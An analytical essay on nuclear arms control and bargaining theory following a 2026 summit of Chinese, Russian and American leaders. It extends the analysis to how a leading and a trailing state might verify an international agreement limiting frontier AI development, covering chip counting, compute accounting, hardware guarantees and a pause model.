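Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about 80 minutes, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders as a group. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. In that point the leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

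The declaration does not limit weapons, set a date for the dialogue, or provide for inspections, data exchanges or other monitoring. It also does not mention missile defence. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi also discussed artificial intelligence.

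*Eurasia Review*'s commentator reads the result favourably, arguing that in February the three governments had no channel for discussing nuclear risks. This overlooks the formal dialogue they have held with Britain and France since 2010. Kimball mentions that dialogue but says it has produced no tangible results on disarmament, and that the five governments made a stronger statement on the subject in January 2022. The new element at Shenzhen was the leaders' personal involvement.

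China also gave one possible sign that its position was shifting. Xi repeated China's old call for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that he left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The omission may have been a courtesy to his guests, since his spokeswoman had restated the substance of that condition only a month earlier.

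The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches, and also proposes a more ambitious voluntary promise to stay within New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so it could keep building for some time. The promise would therefore be easier for Beijing to accept, but less useful to an American government that wants the build-up to stop.

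Russian officials soon played down the prospect of negotiations. On 20 November the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the declaration a possible starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether with the United States alone or with China too. He said nuclear risks could not be considered apart from all the other factors in strategic stability, including new military technologies, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the foreign ministries would continue the work, but no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reported on 26 November.

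## What models and statistics since 1995 say about leads and bargaining

In 1964 the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze that would have kept it behind, and in 1972 it accepted one that left it with more launchers than the United States. China may be putting off talks today for a similar reason. But a state that holds out also loses the benefits an agreement could have brought in the meantime. Models of bargaining help show when holding out is worth that loss and when it is dangerous.

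### When it pays to wait

In the earlier bargaining example, a trailing state could expect between 10 and 30 of a prize worth 100 if it had a one-in-five chance of winning a war, and between 40 and 60 if the odds were even. Suppose now that the prize is an income of 100 a year, a war costs each side the equivalent of 10 a year, and both sides use a discount rate of 10 per cent, so 110 next year is worth 100 today.

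The leading state offers a permanent treaty that divides the income and freezes both sides' forces. It will give the trailing state at most 30 a year, because it could expect 70 from a war. The trailing state can sign, or it can refuse and keep building. To be cautious, assume that waiting brings it only the worst terms in each range, which means 10 a year until it catches up and 40 a year afterwards. Expressed as a steady yearly income, waiting is then worth

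10(1 − δ<sup>*T*</sup>) + 40δ<sup>*T*</sup>

where *T* is the number of years it needs to catch up and δ is what a payment of 1 next year is worth today, about 0.91.

| | Catching up takes 2 years | Catching up takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Best permanent treaty for the trailing state | 30 | 30 |
| Value to the trailing state of waiting | 34.8 | 21.6 |
| Value to the leading state of war now | 70 | 70 |
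| Most the leading state can get by keeping the peace while its rival catches up | 66.9 | 84.6 |

A trailing state should refuse even the best treaty if it expects to catch up within a little over four years, and accept that treaty if it expects to take longer. If it hopes for the middle of each range (20 a year now and 50 later), it should refuse a treaty worth 30 a year unless catching up will take more than about eleven and a half years.

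The trailing state objects only to the freeze. It would accept a temporary agreement worth 10 to 30 a year in either case, as long as it could keep building. A state can therefore be flexible about territory or trade while rejecting every limit on its weapons.

A leading state that does not intend to fight should be willing to offer more than 30. If its rival will soon catch up, the leading state gives up almost nothing by signing a treaty that gives the rival 35, and both avoid the expense of the race. It may still refuse to offer that much because it expects its lead to last. If the leading state thinks its rival needs ten years to catch up, it will consider an offer of 25 generous, but a rival that expects to catch up in two years will reject it. American officials in 1946 mostly expected a long monopoly, so this kind of disagreement may have made the talks on atomic weapons harder.

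States can also disagree about who is ahead. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan before their 1904 war. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on the Russian forces and knew its own army better than any European power did. But it could not prove its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight.

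Fearon's observations suggest that a trailing state would struggle to correct such a mistake by refusing to give way. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because a rival stood firm in a crisis, though he thought they very often revised their view of the rival's willingness to fight. If he is right, Stalin's policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" had some chance of showing the Americans that he was not intimidated, but very little chance of persuading them that he was strong.

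### The leading state's reason to act first

The leading state can also see that its rival is catching up. In the two-year case, the most it could get without a war is the whole 100 for two years and then 60 a year, which is worth 66.9. War now is worth more, at 70, so the trailing state could not prevent it even by handing over everything it has today. In the ten-year case, the trailing state can easily offer enough to keep the peace.

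This is Fearon's account of preventive war. He shows that a declining state will attack if

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning before and after its rise, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight both give to the next period. If the whole catch-up time counts as one period, the left side of the example is 0.21 when catching up takes two years and just below zero when it takes ten. The right side is 0.02 in the first case and can never be negative, so only a fast rise leads to war.

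In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither state misunderstands the other or wants to conquer it. Both would prefer a permanent bargain to a war, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep taking 30 once it is strong enough to demand 40. Fearon does not think this reasoning often causes wars by itself. In 1914, fear of growing Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

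Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of bargaining failure have a common cause, a shift in power from one period to the next that is larger than the amount peace would save. If states are very patient and war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, bargaining breaks down when a state's chance of winning rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold is 25 percentage points, and the trailing state in the example gains 30.

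A concession can also shift power itself, as when a state gives up a mountain pass that protects it. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. Giving up a weapons programme, or showing inspectors where the weapons are, could weaken a state in the same way. Powell's analysis suggests that many small steps are safer than a single large one, because a series of small shifts need not cause a war.

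The threat of attack also changes the trailing state's choice. If that state believes refusing a freeze will bring war, refusing is worth 10 to it instead of 34.8, so it should accept almost any terms. A lead can therefore produce concessions if the trailing state thinks the leader would start a war to keep its advantage. If the trailing state thinks the leader would not, it has reason to wait and may refuse.

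An inspected freeze could in principle remove the leader's reason to attack, because the leader could check that its rival was not catching up. The trailing state would still have to worry about what else the inspectors learned.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

The model in Coe and Vaynman's article has two states, one that might build a weapon and a monitoring state that wants to prevent this. In each round, the monitoring state either proposes a settlement or takes costly action, such as an invasion, limited strikes or an arms build-up of its own. If it proposes a settlement, the other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. The other state then decides, in secret, whether to work on the weapon.

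That secret decision is the only thing the monitoring state does not know. Both sides know how much the programme costs, how likely it is to succeed and what a war would bring. If the programme succeeds, everybody finds out at once, since a state gains bargaining power by showing a new weapon. Before then, the monitoring state may detect the programme, and is more likely to if it has inspectors inside the country.

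Without an agreement, the first state works on the weapon, and the second may attack or build up its own forces. Both would be better off with a deal that gives the first state better terms for staying unarmed. Such a deal has to meet two requirements, which a simplified version with invented numbers can illustrate.

The first is that a state must not expect to gain by cheating. Suppose a secret programme costs 4, has a one-in-four chance of succeeding before the next check, and would be worth 60 if it succeeded. The expected gain from cheating is 11, before counting any penalty. If the deal gives the state a reward of 20, which it loses if anyone discovers the programme, the chance of discovery has to be at least 55 per cent. A quarter of programmes are discovered because they succeed, so monitors need to catch at least 40 per cent of the rest.

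The second requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack. Suppose its own satellites already give it a 10 per cent chance of detection, an attack is worth 50 to it at that level, and it will keep to the deal as long as an attack is worth no more than 65. If each further 10 percentage points of detection adds 3 to the value of an attack, inspections are safe up to a detection rate of 60 per cent. The monitors need at least 40 per cent, so any rate between 40 and 60 will work. If the increase is 10 instead of 3, inspections are safe only up to 25 per cent, which is too low for the monitors, so no deal is possible.

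Surprisingly, in the model, if inspectors learned nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however fast the state could arm and however much it would gain by cheating. Fear of cheating is therefore not enough to explain why arms control is rare. It matters because the inspections that would settle the fear could also give a rival militarily useful information.

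The model has no separate measure of a lead, but a lead would plausibly make both requirements harder to meet. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when a state already has many. A trailing state that could end a monopoly by cheating would therefore need especially close monitoring. A leading state that can destroy what its inspectors find would also gain more from inspections.

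The evidence comes from three sets of negotiations, and the strongest comes from those with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so questioning its staff about weapons could reveal how to kill him, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. The recordings are unusually direct evidence that a weaker state with no active banned weapons programme may still refuse inspectors because it fears how a stronger state could use what they learn.

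Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and checking them would have required inspections that Britain opposed. British stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers worried that France, a friendly country, would see this and stop believing that Britain could defend it. A state may therefore need to hide its weakness from friends, and not only from an enemy as Khrushchev did.

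Coe and Vaynman compare the failed missile talks of the early 1980s with the INF Treaty of 1987. American negotiators limited the inspections and designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspection became less dangerous, or both governments came to think it had, and they reached a deal.

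The Soviet case also shows a weakness in the evidence. If officials who want an agreement tend to play down the danger of inspection, a researcher who relies on their statements will think the danger falls whenever a deal is near. The Soviet change came after Gorbachev took office, and he may have changed his mind about the Americans first and about inspectors afterward. This objection applies less to Iraq, because the records are private and the regime had much to gain from an agreement.

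Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. A weaker state has good reason to doubt that its secrets would be kept, because the CIA used United Nations inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

### Technologies that are hard to limit

The danger of inspection also depends on what inspectors must look at. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. States need closer inspection to detect cheating when the two uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors will see many things unrelated to the treaty.

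They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Some technologies changed over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements had intrusive inspections of a narrow range of sites. |
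| Many uses | 16 cases, including warships. States often relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. States reached almost no agreements. |

In the five cases where a technology has many uses that are hard to tell apart, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons show that whether two rivals reach an agreement can depend on the technology. In 1978 and 1979, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans refused, and could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. The two governments did sign SALT II, which limited missiles, in June 1979. Two later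 rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons also failed, although they agreed to detailed missile inspections in 1987. The overall balance between the two countries cannot explain why they reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons, though their relative positions in space weapons may have differed from their positions in missiles.

Nuclear technology is the most important exception to the idea that lagging states refuse inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left five countries with nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them and admit inspectors. Most countries eventually accepted. Vaynman and Volpe think this was possible partly because nuclear sites are isolated, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspection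 could make an attack less likely by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. A state without the weapon can therefore want inspectors if its greatest fear is that a stronger rival will wrongly suspect it of arming.

West Germany also had an American security guarantee, and the superpowers used both pressure and concessions to get states to join the treaty, so it does not show that a state facing the leading power alone would accept inspectors. Iran is closer to that situation. Coe and Vaynman note that its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but much less access to military bases.

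Researchers often test these theories by comparing the failed missile freeze of 1964 with the successful SALT talks, but several of the theories fit both outcomes. Kieninger attributes the change to Soviet parity. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the end of the decade the missiles stood in their own underground silos. All three conditions changed in the same few years, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of losing a lead from the effect of easier verification.

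Vaynman and Volpe chose the categories themselves and set other influences aside to isolate the effect of technology. Their results show which weapons are hard to limit, other things being equal, but not how a rival's lead changes that difficulty.

### Do states with more nuclear weapons get their way?

Statistical research on nuclear leads has mostly looked at who wins crises. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

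*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in risk-taking. Suppose a state would lose 10 units of value by conceding a dispute and 100 in a nuclear war. It should give way once the risk of war passes 10 per cent. If its rival would also lose 10 by conceding but 200 in a war, because the first state has more weapons, the rival should give way at 5 per cent. The state with the larger arsenal can therefore hold out longer, which Kroenig calls greater "effective resolve", according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics.

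In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) doubt that nuclear weapons help a state make demands. They argue that such weapons are poor tools of conquest and that a state using them to punish a rival would badly damage its own interests. In the bargaining example, such a weapon would not raise the leading state's chance of taking the prize and might make war more damaging for that state, so the rival would have little reason to concede more.

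| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in serious crises | More than 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | The state with the larger arsenal against the state with the smaller one | States with nuclear weapons against states without them |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals | A threat makes the target comply |
| Finding | States with the larger arsenal are over ten times more likely to succeed | Nuclear states' threats are no more likely to succeed |

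The sample size and effect for Kroenig come from a later chapter of his, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*.

The two findings can both be true because Sechser and Fuhrmann's concerns compellence, the use of threats to force a change, while Kroenig's concerns whether states achieve their basic goals, which they can do by keeping what they have. Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin fit both findings. He failed to force a change despite having nuclear weapons, and the United States, which had the larger arsenal, kept its position in the city. A government that hopes its lead will make a rival sign a treaty is attempting compellence, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's result bears more closely on arms control.

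The results also depend on how researchers code each crisis. In Cuba in 1962, the United States had more weapons and got the missiles removed. A researcher could code this as an American victory or, because Kennedy made concessions in return, as a trade. Such choices have a large effect in a small sample. Suppose a dataset has 26 stronger and 26 weaker states, and 20 of the stronger and 2 of the weaker succeed. The stronger states are ten times as likely to succeed, but reclassifying two of the weaker states' defeats as successes reduces the ratio to five. Two states in the same crisis are also not independent cases, because one state's gain is often the other's loss.

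States choose their crises, which could bias both studies. A weak state may give way before a dispute becomes serious, so the data contain mainly the rivals that were most determined to resist. A strong state may also ask for more, as Sechser's bargaining model suggests, and so fail more often even though it has no less influence. Either pattern would hide some of the benefit of a lead. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that their result holds after they allow for selection effects, but no statistical correction can fully account for demands that states never made.

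Kroenig's data could overstate the effect of a larger arsenal. The United States had that advantage for much of the Cold War, but it also had a richer economy and stronger allies. With only 52 observations, it is hard to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the other advantages.

Other researchers disagree about which feature of an arsenal matters. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, respond to Kroenig and, as the title indicates, give more weight to whether weapons can survive an attack than to which side has more of them. This would support the argument about inspection, because a small nuclear power would have reason to care more about hiding its weapons than about matching its rival's numbers. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that results conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways, so a researcher's choice of cases,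 model and coding can lead to a finding of no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one.

The evidence is therefore too weak to support a general rule that nuclear superiority wins disputes, and it is even weaker for the idea that superiority can force a rival to give something up.

### Limits that favour the leader

Much of this research treats arms control as a way for both sides to avoid a loss. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that governments have also used it to compete. A state that seeks an advantage proposes limits on the kinds of weapons in which its rival is strong, but not on those in which it is strong itself.

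Suppose one country has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and its rival has 1,500 missiles with one warhead each. A limit of 1,500 missiles seems generous to the rival but leaves the first country ahead by 3,000 warheads to 1,500. A limit of 1,500 warheads would make them equal, so the leader has good reason to propose the missile limit instead. But its advantage will last only until the rival learns to put three warheads on each missile, which will give the rival 4,500. Something similar happened to the United States after SALT I.

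Maurer compares three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) with research on the causes of war and finds that each offers a defensible way to make war less likely. A country might, for example, deter an attack by staying ahead. The trailing state is unlikely to find this reassuring, because a treaty that prevents war this way also keeps it behind.

Brendan Green's work on nuclear competition also suggests that rivals still care about relative strength once both have enough weapons to retaliate. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* lists it among recent studies that find states constantly trying to offset a rival's nuclear advantage and make the rival's forces easier to destroy. If leaders think this way, a trailing state is right to ask what a proposed arms limit would not cover.

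Coe and Vaynman make a good case that a desire for superiority cannot by itself explain why rivals fail to agree on arms limits. Even a government that wants superiority should prefer to spend less on it. If both sides expect the leader to stay ahead, they could agree on unequal limits and save the money.

The waiting calculation suggests a limit to this objection, which assumes that both sides expect roughly the same race. When the leading state expects to stay ahead and the trailing state expects to catch up, no unequal limit looks fair to both. Competition also affects which proposals a government makes. Nixon's early offers on multiple warheads, for example, would have kept the American lead. A leading state that wants an advantage may not look for agreements that would suit both sides, even if they exist.

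Rivals can most easily agree to limits on competition when each side leads in something. A state that is behind in every respect can offer only a promise not to catch up, and the leader has to compensate it for that promise in some other way. Perry World House describes the general difficulty, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Both parties gain from cooperating, but each wants the best possible terms, and holding out for them delays agreement.

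### Studies of verification itself

The statistics on superiority measure crisis outcomes, not whether a state will accept verification. Khrushchev kept inspectors out after losing the Cuban missile crisis, and West Germany admitted them without any crisis. The statistics therefore do not justify predicting that a bigger lead will make a rival open its laboratories to inspectors.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* is more relevant here because it deals directly with how intrusive verification is. According to New Books Network, she argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible. The Soviet turn to inspection under Gorbachev fits this explanation. In cases where a lead shrank and a new leader came to power at about the same time, political uncertainty could explain an agreement instead of the military balance.

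A direct test of the effect of a lead would need a record of inspection requests, including failed ones, along with the balance of forces at the time and the access each side was willing to give. Signed treaties would not be enough; the 1963 test-ban treaty, for example, does not mention the inspections that Moscow had offered during the talks.

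## Checking an AI agreement between a leading and a trailing state

Artificial intelligence has many uses that are hard to tell apart, like the technologies on which Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements. A data centre training a system to break into computer networks looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Most methods for checking an AI agreement are still proposals, so there is little evidence of how rival governments would respond to them.

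### What an agreement could limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer trains such a system by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who copies the weights has the system. Compute is the processing power, mostly from chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI.

The simplest rule would cap the compute used in any one training run. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that this would not stop progress, because developers would still find better data and methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers limits on research as well as on training.

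A rule could also limit what a system can do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches an agreed level on an objective test. Governments could also require developers to run safety tests before releasing a system, or to report serious incidents.

Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, but they have to test the system itself to check a limit on capability. They can check a duty to report incidents only by finding out about events that a government may have kept quiet.

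*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. The table covers the main kinds of measures. Its last column is an inference from what each side has to hide.

| Method | What it can show | What it could expose | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | How much compute a state admits to having, and where | Total compute and the location of important sites | The follower |
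| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, security and equipment | The follower if it fears attack, the leader if its designs are better |
| Checks on workloads | Whether known chips did the work that the operator declared | Code, training data and research methods | The leader |
| Devices built into chips | Where a chip is, or what it has run | Little if they work, but a hidden flaw could let outsiders spy or take control | Whichever side did not design the device |
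| Interviews | What staff know about projects, tests and incidents | Know-how, and people whom spies could recruit | The leader for know-how, the follower if its government feels insecure |
| Tests of AI systems | Whether a system has a dangerous ability | How strong the system is, and possibly its weights | The leader if the weights leak, the follower if the test reveals weakness |

### Counting the chips

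Each state would first declare its AI chips and data centres, and others could compare the declaration with their own information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations, five of which need no permission from the suspected state. These include infrared satellite images that show the heat of a large data centre, customs records of chip imports, and estimates of electricity use. A determined state could put a data centre underground, or inside a power station to disguise its electricity use.

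*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor, whereas developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

An honest declaration would probably harm the trailing state more than the leader. The declared total would show how far behind it was, as a count of Khrushchev's missiles would have, and might reveal chips obtained in breach of the leader's export controls. Disclosing addresses would also be riskier for the trailing state, because an attack that disabled ten data centres would cripple a country with twelve but only hamper one with a hundred. Still, governments have disclosed equally sensitive sites. Baker notes that nearly all states revealed the locations of their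 nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared those of their nuclear weapon bases.

Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately, since it needs no new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as invasive only while inspectors set it up. Neither method shows what the chips are doing.

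### Checking what the chips do

To check whether a data centre has carried out a forbidden training run, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose the data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the forbidden run would take 2 million. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs to check that the results match. If they can confirm 6 million chip-hours of permitted work, only 1.2 million remain, which is too few for the forbidden run.

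However, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country, not just at one data centre. Five data centres with 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours each would together have enough for three forbidden runs.

To rerun a job, inspectors would need its code and data, which are among the leader's most valuable secrets. Both sides would need to trust the data centre where the inspectors reran it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

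A check that reveals less to inspectors may be more promising. Chips that train a system together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a system that answers questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could therefore limit training by allowing fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. They would need to see the hardware but not the code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, as evidence of how the operator used them. It does not address chips that a state has hidden.

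### Chips that report on themselves

New chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from trusted computers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer that sent the signal. The method reveals little besides the location. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

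More ambitious designs add a secure processor to each AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a processor that could confirm what the chip had run or block forbidden jobs. A protective case would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. If this worked perfectly, a rival would learn almost nothing except whether a state had kept the rules, which would remove much of the transparency-security trade-off.

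But both sides would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A trailing state that depended on the leading state's designs could fear a similar flaw that let the leading state spy on its chips or switch them off. Every device could instead contain two security processors, one from each side, and lock itself if the processors gave different results.

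Inspectors could test finished devices too. If they took apart one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of further research. Physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely more on the intrusive methods that rivals are most likely to resist.

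### Asking staff and testing systems

Staff may know about a secret project, a failed safety test or an incident that their employer never reported. Counting chips would not reveal the failed test or the incident. A government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

A researcher who explains a safety test may also reveal how the system works, so interviews could pass know-how from the leading state to the trailing one. An insecure government may fear, as Iraq's did, that the answers would help an enemy attack its leaders.

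To check a limit on capability, inspectors have to test the system and confirm that it is the one the developer actually uses. Some AI chips can already create a protected area that runs only programs both sides have approved, so testers could see the results without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They also warn that testing methods are still at an early stage, so even an honest test might miss a dangerous ability.

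Counting hardware is likely to worry the trailing state more, while examining software is likely to worry the leading state more. The weaker side had more to fear from inspectors in most of the nuclear cases, but with AI the leading state may be the one that refuses inspection.

### How large is the gap?

Most published measures compare open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In recent tests, the leading open systems come from Chinese companies and the leading closed ones mostly from American ones, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

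Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in May 2026 that the best open systems had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. In July the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Newer figures appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies.

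| Measure | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open systems |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May | 4 months |
| AISI, tests of single cyber skills | July | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | July | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October | 6 to 7 months |

The answer depends partly on the length of the task, because an open system can match a rival on single skills and still fail to carry out a long attack. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer of these simulations, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

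The measured gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis, found the gap to be almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. A four-month lag on public tests might therefore actually be seven or eight months.

New systems can also quickly change the size of a state's lead. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well below the latest frontier systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a system on a stronger one's output, may help explain the gap.

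These tests cannot include systems that companies have not released, so the real gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller. They also cannot measure how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped, which matters more for an agreement than the current gap.

### How long could a pause last?

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint by the economist Gan (2026), models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. Its numbers are illustrative rather than estimates of real capabilities or risks, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

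The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is

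*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

where *G* is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research.

Both countries then agree to stop improving their systems but continue safety research. Each is tempted to cheat, because Gan gives the outcomes these values, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
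| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The values depend on assumed costs and stakes, and on the assumption that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both states pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race.

If monitors catch cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of this reaches about 32 per cent. That is a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government worried about its security would probably want a higher chance of detection in time.

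Discovering a violation helps only if it happens before the follower has caught up. The less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring has to be, and the more it costs. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, sufficient monitoring costs no more than 1.5 only if the time to respond is at least 6.89 months.

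The longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret programme needs to catch up, even though the gap in capability stays the same. Compute keeps doubling every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Follower's catch-up time in months | Will both countries pay for enough monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | Yes |
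| 12 | 8.61 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date when both countries would still pay for enough monitoring.

They could extend this to month 25.5 by committing to the same safety research and verifying it. Gan assumes that the extra research would cut the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. This makes the pause worth more and cheating less tempting, so having 5.44 months to respond is enough.

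Halving the cost of monitoring instead reduces the time needed to 3.45 months and extends the date to month 31.8. The calculation does not apply after that date because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating country could catch up, so the date does not mark a failure of cooperation. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the two countries will not agree even at the start.

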